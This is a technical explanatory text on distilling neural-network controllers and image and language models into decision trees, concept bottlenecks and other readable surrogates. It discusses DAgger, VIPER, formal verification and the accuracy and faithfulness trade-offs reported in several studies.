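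4. Have an expert read the whole student. The reader should know the business and how the lender collected its data, and should be free to reject a student with excellent scores. Warning signs include a feature that predicts too well, a risk that falls where it ought to rise, and a value that staff record only after making a decision. A very short tree may mean that the problem is simple or that the student has found a shortcut. To find out, the lender can remove the main feature, retrain, and see what replaces it. If nobody can explain why a rule works, the lender should trace it back to the original records before any applicant is refused because of it.

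## Replacing a learned controller with a decision tree

A controller acts repeatedly on the same system, and each action helps determine the situation it faces next. The lender's model, by contrast, decides each application separately, so a mistake about one applicant doesn't affect the next. A controller might balance a pole on a moving cart, switch connections in a power grid, or choose the picture quality for the next few seconds of a video. Engineers often train such controllers as neural networks by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and adjusts to increase a numerical reward. They can then distil the network into a decision tree.

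### Why copying errors grow

Suppose a student learns to balance the pole from recordings in which the teacher never lets it lean far. The student's first mistake tilts the pole further than in any of the recordings. The student has no examples of how to recover, so it probably makes another mistake, and the pole falls. Testing the student on more of the teacher's recordings would not reveal the problem, because they contain no such states either.

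Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how fast the damage can grow. Let *ε* be the student's error rate on the states that the teacher visits, *T* the number of steps in a run, and 1 the highest possible cost of a step. The student's total cost can exceed the teacher's by as much as

$$T^2\varepsilon$$

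The student's losses can grow with the square of the run's length because one mistake can spoil every later step. If a student errs on 0.1% of the states the teacher visits and never recovers from a mistake, it loses about 19 steps of a 200-step run on average. A classifier with the same error rate would get an average of only 0.2 of 200 separate cases wrong.

Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), an algorithm that trains a first student on the teacher's recordings, then lets the student control the system and records the states it reaches. The teacher labels each of these states with the action it would have taken. DAgger adds the labelled states to the training data, fits a new student, and repeats. A human expert would soon tire of this labelling, but a neural network can label as many states as the developer wants.

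With enough rounds, the student's extra cost is at most about *uTε*, where *ε* is now the error rate on states that the students visit. The factor *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. It is small if the teacher can always recover within a few steps, but may be as large as *T* if one wrong action can end the run, in which case the guarantee is no better than before.

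Access to the teacher matters most when actions are continuous, such as the amount of force to apply. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies learners that have only recordings of the teacher. Their errors grow at most polynomially with the length of the run when actions are discrete, but can grow exponentially when actions are continuous, even in a system that settles by itself after a disturbance. The main theorem covers learners whose output changes smoothly, so it doesn't apply directly to trees, whose output jumps from leaf to leaf.

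Experiments also support letting the student take control during training. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled existing neural networks into about 40,000 simpler controllers, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. On classic control tasks and simulated robots, students trained with DAgger earned more reward than those trained only on the teacher's recordings.

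### How VIPER builds a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to decision trees. Their algorithm, VIPER, also uses the teacher's estimates of how much each action matters. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the teacher from then on, and let *V*(*s*) be the reward from following the teacher throughout. VIPER works as follows:

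1. Run the teacher several times and record each state with the teacher's action.
2. Give each recorded state a weight equal to the reward that the worst possible action would lose:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

3. Draw a new training set from the recorded states, choosing each with a probability proportional to its weight, and fit a tree to it with the standard algorithm CART.
4. Run this tree several times, label the states it reaches with the teacher's actions, and add them to the record.
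5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the tree that does best in validation.

Suppose the pole is upright and the teacher's expected future reward is 200 points. The worst push would lower that to 199, so the state has a weight of 1. When the pole is about to fall, the right push might still earn 150 points and the wrong one only 2, which gives a weight of 148. The second state is 148 times as likely to enter the training set, so the tree's splits are used for the decisions that keep the pole up.

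Bastani and colleagues give an example in which agreement with the teacher is a misleading target. In a simplified version, a corridor has a prize behind a side door near the left end, a slightly smaller prize at the right end, and nothing at the left end. The teacher walks left and goes through the side door. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the door, but it wins nothing. It would win nearly as much as the teacher by always walking right, even though it would then disagree with the teacher almost everywhere.

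The weights are only a rough guide, because they depend on the worst action rather than the mistake the student is likely to make. If two actions are equally good and a third is disastrous, the state gets a high weight even if the tree only confuses the two good ones. The theory behind VIPER also assumes a kind of loss function that tree algorithms don't have. The method is therefore a heuristic for trees, and experiments have to show how well it works.

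In the main experiment, the teacher was a network that played the video game Pong perfectly, winning all 21 points. VIPER used 80 rounds of ten recorded runs each. The table gives the sizes of the smallest VIPER tree and the smallest DAgger tree that reached each score. Unlike VIPER, DAgger doesn't weight the states.

| Score (from −21 to 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
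| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, which is a lot to read. The tree that scored 20 has only 64 leaves, so someone who wants to understand the controller might prefer it even though it scores one point lower.

The teacher played from the pixels on the screen, but the tree received a few numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball and paddle. When deployed, the tree would still need another program to compute those numbers from the pixels, and that program might itself be a black box.

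Training a tree directly is harder for controllers than for loans, because no recorded outcomes show which action was right in each state. On the pole-balancing task, Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with an older method that learns a tree from rewards alone. The older method scored 104 out of 200 after 200,000 runs. VIPER scored 200 with a tree of three nodes (one question and two possible answers).

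### Proving what a tree will do

When a controller is a decision tree, engineers can sometimes prove how it will behave in every run of a certain kind, whereas tests show only how it behaved in the runs they tried.

One provable property is robustness, or how far the inputs can shift before the action changes. Each leaf of a tree covers a box-shaped region in which feature *i* lies between a lower limit *l_i* and an upper limit *u_i*. The smallest shift that moves a state *s* into that box, if every feature may change by up to the same amount, is

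$$\max_i\; \max(l_i - s_i,\; s_i - u_i,\; 0)$$

The state's robustness is the smallest of these distances over all the leaves with a different action. The calculation visits each leaf once, so small trees are quick to check, whereas checking a neural network is NP-hard in general.

Bastani and colleagues measured robustness at five states of Pong. Each measurement took under 3 seconds for the 769-node tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the 7,967-node tree. For a neural network, the verification tool Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. This network was trained on the same inputs as the tree and was separate from the teacher, which played from pixels. Kohler and colleagues object that programs for verifying trees and networks differ too much for their running times to show which model is more interpretable. That is a fair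 point about interpretability, but an engineer who needs a proof still gets one much sooner with the tree.

A robust controller can still choose bad actions. Proving that a controller never loses also requires equations for how the system responds, which were unavailable for the Atari game. Bastani and colleagues therefore wrote a toy version in which the ball bounces off three walls and a paddle. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests.

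This tree never loses if a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The ball moves in straight lines between bounces, and the tree gives one action in each box, so this condition can be written as a long combination of linear inequalities. A program called a solver can search for a starting state that violates the condition.

The solver found that the tree could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network handled that start correctly, so distillation had introduced the flaw, and the tests had not revealed it. Examining this case led the researchers to a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action. They added one question at the top of the tree to send those states to a safer action, and the solver then proved that the tree never loses. Making the paddle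 slightly longer also fixed the problem. Each proof took less than 5 seconds. A similar repair to a neural network would usually mean retraining it, with no guarantee that its other behaviour would stay the same.

How useful a proof is depends on the property it establishes. Both the network and the tree balanced the pole with a perfect score, but neither was stable, meaning that neither brought the pole back to rest upright, because the reward only required that the pole not fall. To get a stable tree, Bastani and colleagues had to switch to a teacher from classical control theory, and even then they could prove stability only for small disturbances and an approximate model of the physics.

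In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) applied this approach to five simulated drones that exchange messages while they look for three targets on a grid. The trees agreed with the drones' networks on 97.9% of held-out states and met 16 of 18 requirements. The estimated probability of a collision was 0.3% per run, below the limit of 1%. The drones captured all three targets less often than required, and they didn't divide their roles clearly enough.

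Here the trees were surrogates, and the aim was to learn about the networks. If the tree disagrees with the network at a rate *ε*, the network's chance of an accident in a run of *H* steps is at most

$$p_{\text{network}} \le p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon$$

With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, the last term is 4.2. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound gives no information. Farooq and Iqbal therefore also simulated the networks and found collision rates close to those of the trees. If the trees flew the drones instead, the result for the trees would apply directly.

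Even for the trees, the result is an estimate, not a strict proof. The calculation covers two drones at a time and uses 1,000 recorded runs to predict how the others will behave. By Farooq and Iqbal's own figures, errors in these predictions could add up to 1.68 percentage points with seven drones, which is more than the 1% limit. Each tree also had about 1,800 leaves. A computer can verify a tree that size, but a person can't read it, so the researchers suggest reading only the 8 to 15 nodes that lead to possible collisions.

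### A power-grid tree that outlasted its teacher

The controller in Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, operates a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. When a line is close to its limit, the controller can reconnect equipment within a substation to send power along other routes. It has 219 possible actions and decides every five minutes.

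The researchers recorded states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit, labelled each with three actions drawn from the teacher's probabilities, and fitted a tree with 100 leaves. On test states, the tree chose the teacher's most likely action 78.3% of the time and one of its top three 99.9% of the time. They also ran each controller on 100 new three-week episodes, which end early if the grid fails.

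| Controller | Episodes completed | Average length (days) |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 3 | 5.5 |
| Teacher | 37 | 13.5 |
| Tree | 59 | 16.4 |

The tree's lead of 22 episodes in 100 is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that trees make better grid controllers than networks. The teacher was only partly trained, and it sampled its actions from a probability distribution. At the end of training, its choices were about as uncertain as a uniform draw among four actions. The tree always takes the same action in the same state, so part of its advantage may come from avoiding the teacher's less likely actions.

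A fair test would make the teacher always take its most likely action, but Dmitruka and Freivalds report no such run. They also distilled a random forest with 190,628 nodes from the same data. It too completed 59 episodes, and its total running time in the simulated grid was within two steps of the tree's. The two students differed greatly in form, so the gain probably came from something they shared, such as choosing actions deterministically or training only on stressed states.

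The task was also easier than the 219 available actions suggest. One leaf covers 89.6% of the recorded states and always reconfigures the same substation. Most of the smaller leaves lead to one other action. This may explain why the tree worked without DAgger's extra rounds. It also suggests a simple baseline that the study doesn't include, taking the largest leaf's action whenever a line is under stress. If this did nearly as well as the tree, the grid might not need a learned tree.

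The learned controller relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the decision tree relied mainly on how the equipment was currently connected. Engineers can easily check a rule about connections. But the same connections can occur with light or heavy loads, and a tree that mostly ignores the loads may respond to both in the same way.

In one completed episode, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, so the episode continued and the tree's final score barely reflected the danger. Dmitruka and Freivalds consider the tree a candidate for use with safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous actions and a conservative controller that takes over in unfamiliar conditions.

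### Smooth movement and several motors

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled publicly available networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. The table shows average rewards for eight of their ten tasks. Higher rewards are better, including for the two tasks with negative rewards.

| Task | Action at each step | Teacher | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
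| Balance a pole | one of 2 | 500 | 488 |
| Drive a car up a hill | one of 3 | −101 | −102 |
| Swing up a two-part arm | one of 3 | −84 | −86 |
| Land a spacecraft | one of 4 | 149 | 233 |
| Land a spacecraft | 2 continuous values | 262 | 236 |
| Swim (Swimmer) | 2 continuous values | 355 | 355 |
| Run (HalfCheetah) | 6 continuous values | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walk (Walker2d) | 6 continuous values | 3,917 | 1,815 |

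The tree for Swimmer matched its teacher, so continuous actions are not always a problem. The two tasks with large losses need six motors to work together. Each leaf gives one fixed setting for all six. Even four levels of force per motor would give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, four times the number of leaves in the tree. Ringer and Tokic also think the limit on leaves probably caused the losses.

Larger trees can do better, but they stop being readable. VIPER's tree for the same kind of running robot had 9,757 nodes and earned 4,014 points, or 96% of its teacher's 4,189. This percentage isn't directly comparable to the 56% in the table because VIPER's teacher was far weaker.

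The spacecraft task also shows that a student's success depends on its teacher. In the table, the tree with four possible actions beat a poor teacher by a wide margin. *DiPRL* (2026), which proposes a rival way of learning readable controllers, reports the opposite on the same task, with scores of 283 for its teacher and 164 for the VIPER tree. The two trees may have differed in size, but these results give no reason to expect a tree to beat a well-trained teacher.

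Ringer and Tokic then tried to make the trees smaller. Their most successful method counts how often the controller uses each node, removes the least used ones, and runs the smaller tree again. If the reward drops too far, the method restores those nodes and tries removing fewer. This check is necessary because some rarely used nodes handle emergencies. For the spacecraft with continuous actions, the average reward fell from 236 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116, then rose to 206 with 32. The rise may be partly luck, since rewards varied greatly between runs. A good average can also still include some crashes.

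Even when a tree completes its task, it may move badly. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, distilled a pole-balancing network into a tree with at most seven questions on any path. They disturbed the teacher with random noise while recording it, so that the data included recoveries from dangerous positions. They also gave the tree a new feature, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its speed of rotation:

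$$\text{urgency} = \theta + K_d\,\dot\theta$$

A decision tree normally compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so it would need many splits to combine angle and speed. If the tree is given a feature that already combines them, one split is enough.

The tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test runs, but it rapidly switched the direction of its force, while the network pushed smoothly. The pole swung between two angles instead of standing still. In a real machine, this switching could wear out the motor and other parts. The reward counted only the steps survived, so the tree and the network both got perfect scores.

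Al-Tamari and Kadour describe the tree as provably stable, but 50 successful runs don't prove stability. They also report swings of about 0.5 radians in each direction, although a run is supposed to fail at about 0.21, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. To reduce wear, they suggest smoothing the tree's output with a filter. Another option is to put a linear formula in each leaf, as VIPER's stable pole-balancing tree does, so that the force changes gradually within the leaf.

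### Trees for video streaming and data centres

Some controllers have to decide very quickly or run on cheap hardware. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduces Metis, a tool that applies VIPER's approach to controllers for computer networks. One of these controllers, Pensieve, chooses one of six video quality levels for every few seconds of a stream. Another, AuTO, schedules data transfers in a data centre.

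The trees performed within 2% of the original networks. For Pensieve, a tree with 200 leaves performed less than 0.6% worse, and the extra time to load the web page fell from 9.36 seconds to 0.06 because the browser no longer had to download a neural network. AuTO's network took 62 milliseconds per decision, so many short transfers finished before it could schedule them. The tree was about 27 times faster, so it could schedule more of them.

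Metis also helped correct a fault in Pensieve. The network almost never chose two of the six quality levels. On a connection that could carry 3,000 kilobits per second, the best choice was always the 2,850 level, but Pensieve chose it only 0.4% of the time and kept switching between 1,850 and 4,300. The first tree copied this behaviour. Meng and colleagues then duplicated the examples of the two rare levels until each level made up about 1% of the training data. The new tree did about 1% better than the network on average. Converting a network takes less than 40 seconds, so engineers can try many such corrections in the hours or days that retraining the network might take.

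### Which controllers suit a tree

A tree works best when it has a few inputs with clear meanings. For the drones, trees trained on the raw observations agreed with the networks only 78.2% of the time. Adding features such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages from neighbours raised agreement to 97.9%. Designing such features takes knowledge of the task, and the controller has to be able to calculate them reliably as it runs.

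Having many inputs is a more serious obstacle. In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) tested trees on battles in the video game StarCraft II, where each unit receives information about itself and the units around it. With three soldiers, VIPER's trees won 77.8% of battles. With eight, they won 0.7%, though they still chose the teacher's action 76.5% of the time. DAgger's trees agreed with the teacher 76.7% of the time and won 22.8% of battles. Liu and colleagues, who were promoting their own method, suggest that VIPER's weighting discards too many useful examples in complicated battles. The difference in wins could not have been predicted from the agreement rates, so a developer has to let the student run the system and measure the results.

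The controller should also have a simple choice of actions, either picking from a short list or setting one or two continuous values where jerky changes do no harm. It helps if the controller makes the same few decisions most of the time, as it did in the power grid. A short list of actions is not enough, however. On DoorKey, a small grid world in which an agent has to fetch a key and open a door, *DiPRL* reports a score of 0.97 for the teacher and 0.55 for VIPER's tree.

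The current inputs must also contain everything the decision depends on. Some networks keep information from earlier steps in an internal memory, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary tree can't reproduce this. Their example is systems that detect intrusions by reading a stream of network traffic. If the missing information is simple, such as the previous choice of video quality, the developer can add it as an input. Pensieve's tree uses that previous choice for its first splits.

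## Replacing parts of image and language models

The controllers that a tree could replace well had a few inputs with clear meanings, such as an angle or the load on a power line. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and no rule about just one of them is useful. If the camera moves slightly, almost every input changes, even though the picture still shows the same bird. A tree that splits on single pixels would have to learn to recognise the bird separately at every position. A sum of one-pixel curves does no better, because whether a bright pixel belongs to a wing depends on the pixels around it.

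A single word carries more meaning than a single pixel, but word order also matters. "The tenant owes the landlord" and "the landlord owes the tenant" contain the same words, so a model that adds up a score for each word gives both the same total. Listing every possible sequence is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. Stanton and colleagues found that even a network with the same design as the original can be a poor copy of it.

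Developers can instead replace part of such a model with an interpretable one. The interpretable model can replace the last stage, handle the easier cases, copy the original's behaviour on one narrow task, or replace some of the inner layers. Each approach leaves something opaque, and how useful the interpretable part is depends on what remains opaque.

### Replacing the last stage with named concepts

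Most of an image classifier's layers turn the picture into an embedding, a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. A short final stage turns the embedding into an answer. A concept bottleneck adds a step between the embedding and the answer that scores named concepts, such as "striped" or "yellow belly", and the answer depends only on those scores.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) trained networks in this form from the start, which requires training images labelled with every concept. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, add the bottleneck to a finished network:

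1. For each concept, take 50 images that show it and 50 that don't, and compute their embeddings.
2. Fit a linear boundary between the two groups. The direction at right angles to the boundary is the concept's vector, *c_i*.
3. Score any new image *x*, with embedding *f*(*x*), by how far it lies in that direction:

$$\text{score}_i(x) = \frac{f(x)\cdot c_i}{\lVert c_i\rVert^2}$$

4. Train a sparse linear model to predict the correct label from the scores.

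The images in step 1 can come from a different dataset. If no suitable images are available, a model such as CLIP, which maps images and text into the same space, can supply a vector for the word "stripes". The new last stage learns from true labels rather than the old stage's outputs, so this method replaces the old stage but does not, strictly speaking, distill it.

The table gives accuracy for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the bird dataset CUB, average precision for COCO-Stuff, and AUC for the two sets of skin images. The last column gives results after adding a correction computed from the whole embedding.

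| Dataset | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| CUB | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC (skin) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The result on HAM10000 is impressive because the model used only eight concepts. It counted a "blue-whitish veil" towards a malignant lesion and regular streaks towards a benign one, as dermatologists do. On ISIC, which tests the same network on images from another collection, the concept model scored 0.736 and the original 0.821, too large a gap to call a match, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues do. On CIFAR-100, 170 concepts were too few to separate 100 classes. Using 527 concepts from CLIP instead raised the accuracy to 0.600, still ten points below the original. *Label-Free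 Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that such models often perform significantly worse than ordinary networks unless they include a correction that people cannot interpret.

The correction is a second linear model, *r*, which works on the embedding itself:

$$\text{output}(x) = g\bigl(\text{scores}(x)\bigr) + r\bigl(f(x)\bigr)$$

Developers fix the concept part *g* before training *r*, so *r* learns only what the concepts miss. But *r* uses the numbers in an embedding, which have no names, so no one can interpret it. On CIFAR-100, the corrected model was right on 68% of images, compared with 52% for the concepts alone. The correction therefore changed the answer on at least 16 of every 100 images, and the list of concepts can't explain those answers. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) also describes how the correction preserves performance but makes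 the model less faithful to its bottleneck.

Another remedy is to choose concepts that the network already uses. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts directions from the network's embeddings, uses vision-language models to name and score them, and rebuilds each embedding from a few of the selected concepts. This may lose less information, but the concept names come from another black-box model.

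### Whether the concepts mean what their names say

A linear last stage is readable only if each concept score measures the concept it is named after, so a "stripes" score must measure stripes. *Concept Bottleneck Models* found that recovering concepts from a finished network is harder than training a network to predict them. In one comparison, the correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.84 for networks with a built-in bottleneck and 0.72 for linear probes on an ordinary network.

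Accuracy on the task does not reveal such errors. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) built bottlenecks from random vectors, which have no meaning. On CIFAR-100, bottlenecks with named concepts were only marginally more accurate than bottlenecks with the same number of random vectors.

A network with just two numbers in its embedding, *a₁* and *a₂*, shows why. Take two arbitrary "concepts":

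$$p = a_1 + 2a_2, \qquad q = 3a_1 - a_2$$

A little algebra recovers the embedding:

$$a_1 = \frac{p+2q}{7}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{3p-q}{7}$$

Any linear last stage that worked on *a₁* and *a₂* can therefore work just as well on *p* and *q*. The same holds for larger embeddings if there are at least as many random scores as independent directions in which the embeddings vary. Schmalwasser and colleagues cite evidence that there are usually far fewer of these directions than entries in the embedding, so a fairly short list of meaningless concepts can be enough.

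To test separately whether the scores matched their named concepts, they used artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, with known concepts and 36 classes. For each bottleneck, they compared an ordinary last stage, trained on the bottleneck's own scores, with the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes. The correct rule can succeed only if the scores measure the concepts they are named after.

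| Source of the concept labels | Concepts right | Trained last stage | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Someone who checked only the trained last stage would have approved all six. In the bottom row, 85% of the concept predictions were right even though Grounding DINO, an object detector, seldom found the concepts in these simple drawings. This is possible because a model that never detects a concept is still right 83% of the time if the concept appears in one image out of six.

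Random mistakes in the labels did little harm because they cancel out during training. A concept's vector is thrown off only when the label's error multiplied by the network's activations, averaged over all images, is far from zero. For random errors, that average is close to zero. But if the labeller marks a boat in every image that contains water, the average is not close to zero, and the score for "boat" partly measures water.

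A developer who borrows concept images from another dataset can estimate whether the concepts will carry over to a new task, even without concept labels for that task. The developer trains a simple classifier to distinguish the embeddings of the borrowed images from those of the task's images. If the classifier can't tell them apart, the concepts will probably carry over. In the experiments with artificial images, a measure based on this classifier's error rate had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy.

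Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose ranking automatic labellers by how strongly their errors correlate with the network's activations. This seems less dependable, since Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation of the three labellers (0.142, against 0.152 and 0.155) but its bottleneck did worst under the correct rule. Checking the concept scores by hand on a few hundred images would be a better test.

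### Wrapper boxes

A developer can also explain each decision by examples, without naming what the embedding represents. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) train a language model as usual, then replace its last stage with an older kind of classifier fitted to its embeddings. One such classifier, nearest neighbours, finds the training texts whose embeddings are closest to the new text's and takes a majority vote of their labels. Those texts fully explain the vote, but not how the model produced the embeddings. Caruana and co-workers had already suggested using nearest neighbours and trees on a network's hidden activations in 1999.

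The table shows the results for DeBERTa, the strongest of the three language models in the main test. The two tasks were recognising toxic statements and judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Last stage | Toxic statements, accuracy | Share of toxic statements caught | Sentence pairs, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.8% | 73.9% | 91.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 68.3% | 91.0% |
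| Decision tree | 82.6% | 62.1% | 91.9% |
| Clusters | 82.2% | 69.4% | 90.9% |

Su and colleagues call the wrappers largely comparable to the original models, which is fair for accuracy, and most of the differences they measured were not statistically significant. But the decision tree missed 38% of the toxic statements, compared with 26% for the original model, and made up for it with fewer false alarms. That difference would matter to a website that chose its model to catch abuse.

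The "clusters" row is the most surprising, because that classifier keeps only two or three average embeddings and gives each new text the label of the nearest one. It does well because training has already separated the classes inside the network, so nearly all the difficult processing happens before the readable stage.

Examples give people a way to dispute a decision. Someone whose post a website has removed could object that the examples behind the decision had the wrong labels. Su and colleagues searched for sets of training texts whose removal would reverse a decision. With nearest neighbours they always found such a set. The median size was 211 texts for the toxic statements, which is a lot to ask someone to read, and about 78 for the sentence pairs. With the tree they found one in only 12% and 3% of cases, respectively, because they searched only within the leaf that the text fell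 into.

She could not find out why the network treats her post as similar to those examples. If it places a complaint about a slur next to messages that use the slur, the neighbours will show the mistake but not its cause. Su and colleagues state that a wrapper explains its own decisions and does not try to imitate the original model. In Zhou's terms, this is using a network to learn rather than describing the network.

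### Sending the difficult cases to the black box

A readable model may handle most cases well and a few badly. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, divide the cases up accordingly, in a procedure they call "route, interpret, repeat":

1. Compute concept scores for each image, as in a concept bottleneck.
2. Train a selector, which reads the scores and decides whether a case is suitable, together with a readable "expert", which imitates the black box on the suitable cases and gives its reasons as a logical formula.
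3. Train a new black box on what the expert failed to reproduce, concentrating on the cases that the selector turned away.
4. Repeat with the new black box, until the experts cover at least 90% of cases or the accuracy of what remains falls below 70%.

If *π_i* is the probability that selector *i* accepts a case, the case reaches expert *k* with probability

$$\pi_k \prod_{i=1}^{k-1} (1-\pi_i)$$

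If each selector accepts 40% of the cases that reach it, three experts cover 78% of all cases and five cover 92%.

Different experts can base the same answer on different features. For the bay-breasted warbler, one expert's formula included grey legs and another's included a plain belly. A single model for all images would need one formula that covers every bay-breasted warbler. The table shows accuracy on four combinations of dataset and network.

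| Dataset and network | Black box, all cases | Experts, covered cases | Coverage | Experts and final black box, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet | 0.88 | 0.86 | 90% | 0.84 |
| Birds, vision transformer | 0.92 | 0.91 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Animals, ResNet | 0.89 | 0.87 | 91% | 0.86 |
| Animals, vision transformer | 0.99 | 0.97 | 94% | 0.94 |

Ghosh and colleagues compare the first two columns of figures and conclude that the experts don't compromise performance. This comparison favors the experts, because it leaves the hardest cases out of their score but not out of the black box's. On all cases, the drop for birds with the ResNet is four points, not two. The figures also imply that the final black box was right on only about two thirds of the difficult birds. The original network did poorly on these too. If it did equally poorly, it must have scored about 0.90 on the cases that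 the experts covered, four points better than they did.

Ghosh and colleagues used the formulas to find a shortcut in a network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In most of the training photographs, the background matched the bird. The network recognised 96% of waterbirds in front of water and 67% of those in front of land. An expert's formula for one misclassified waterbird included the forest behind it. After the researchers removed the background information from the network and extracted new experts, the figures were 89% and 91%.

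Three parts of the system remain opaque. A network still computes the concept scores, the selectors are themselves small networks, and a black box handles the remaining cases.

For tables of data, a tree can do the selecting. Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, grow small trees in which a leaf can either give an answer or pass the case on, to another small tree and eventually to a black box. Each tree minimises

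$$\tau\,(\text{leaves}-1) + \text{errors} + \eta\,(\text{cases passed on})$$

where *τ* is the price of an extra leaf and *η* the price of passing on a case. Suppose that a leaf holds 1,000 of the lender's applicants, that the best single answer is wrong for 60 of them and that the black box is wrong for 30. With *η* at 0.02, passing them all on costs 30 + 20 = 50, which is less than 60, so the leaf passes them on. With *η* at 0.04 it costs 70, and the leaf gives its own answer.

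In a bicycle rental example, two trees with 13 leaves in total come before the black box, and every route is readable until a case leaves the trees. But the black box may seem better on the cases it receives only because it has overfitted them. Heile and colleagues report that its error rate on those cases can be more than ten times the trees' error rate on the rest. Some of this difference is unavoidable because the trees keep the easy cases, but the researchers reduce the overfitting by also training the black box on nearby cases that the trees handle, with less weight on those further away. The difference means that the lender's applicants who get no readable reason would also get the least reliable decisions.

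Those applicants may belong disproportionately to one group. In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) measure the largest difference between groups in the share of people who get a readable decision. If the lender's rules cover 90% of salaried applicants and 50% of self-employed ones, the difference is 40 percentage points. With four salaried applicants for each self-employed one, overall coverage would still be 82%. Across four methods and three standard datasets, they found substantial differences whenever the rules and the black box both handled many cases. Limiting the difference during training reduced it with little loss of accuracy.

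They also looked at individuals. Several hybrids can be equally accurate and still send different people to the black box. If a share *s* of the good models gives someone a readable decision, they define the arbitrariness of her treatment as

$$1 - 2\,\bigl|s - \tfrac12\bigr|$$

This value is 0 if all the models treat an applicant the same way and 1 if they split evenly. If an applicant's value is near 1, whether she gets a reason depends on which model the lender happened to pick.

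### Replacing a language model on one narrow task

A company may use a general language model for a single job. Suppose the lender uses one to identify letters in which customers ask for a payment holiday. The replacement only needs to identify those letters, and a linear model that adds up points for phrases such as "lost my job" might do that well enough.

The lender can distil the language model like any other teacher, with old letters as the transfer set. Soft labels are available if the provider reveals how probable the model considered "yes" and "no". The language model computes the log-probability of a token *t* as

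$$\log P(t) = z\cdot u_t - C$$

where *z* is its internal state after reading the letter, *u_t* is a fixed vector for the token, and *C* is a constant that depends on the whole vocabulary. An outsider can't calculate *C*, but it cancels in the difference:

$$\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}) = z\cdot(u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}})$$

*Surrogate Fidelity* uses this quantity to compare language models, and a linear student can be trained to predict it. Some providers don't reveal probabilities, so only hard labels are available. This was true of the Claude and GPT-5 families at the time of that study.

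The readable features are harder to get than the labels. Single words used as features lose their context, so "I can pay now" and "I can't pay now" differ by one word that also appears in hundreds of irrelevant places. The lender can add phrases, or have a language model write each feature as a short piece of code, as Poesia and Sampaio did for text and chess before fitting a decision tree. The lender only has to inspect the code once, because the language model isn't used when a letter arrives. If the lender instead has a language model answer "does the writer mention illness?" for every letter, the tree is readable but each of its inputs comes from a black box.

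Rawal and colleagues used their additive model only to explain the language model that predicts court appeals, and Hayes and colleagues replaced only some attention heads with programs. Neither study shows how well such a replacement would work in deployment.

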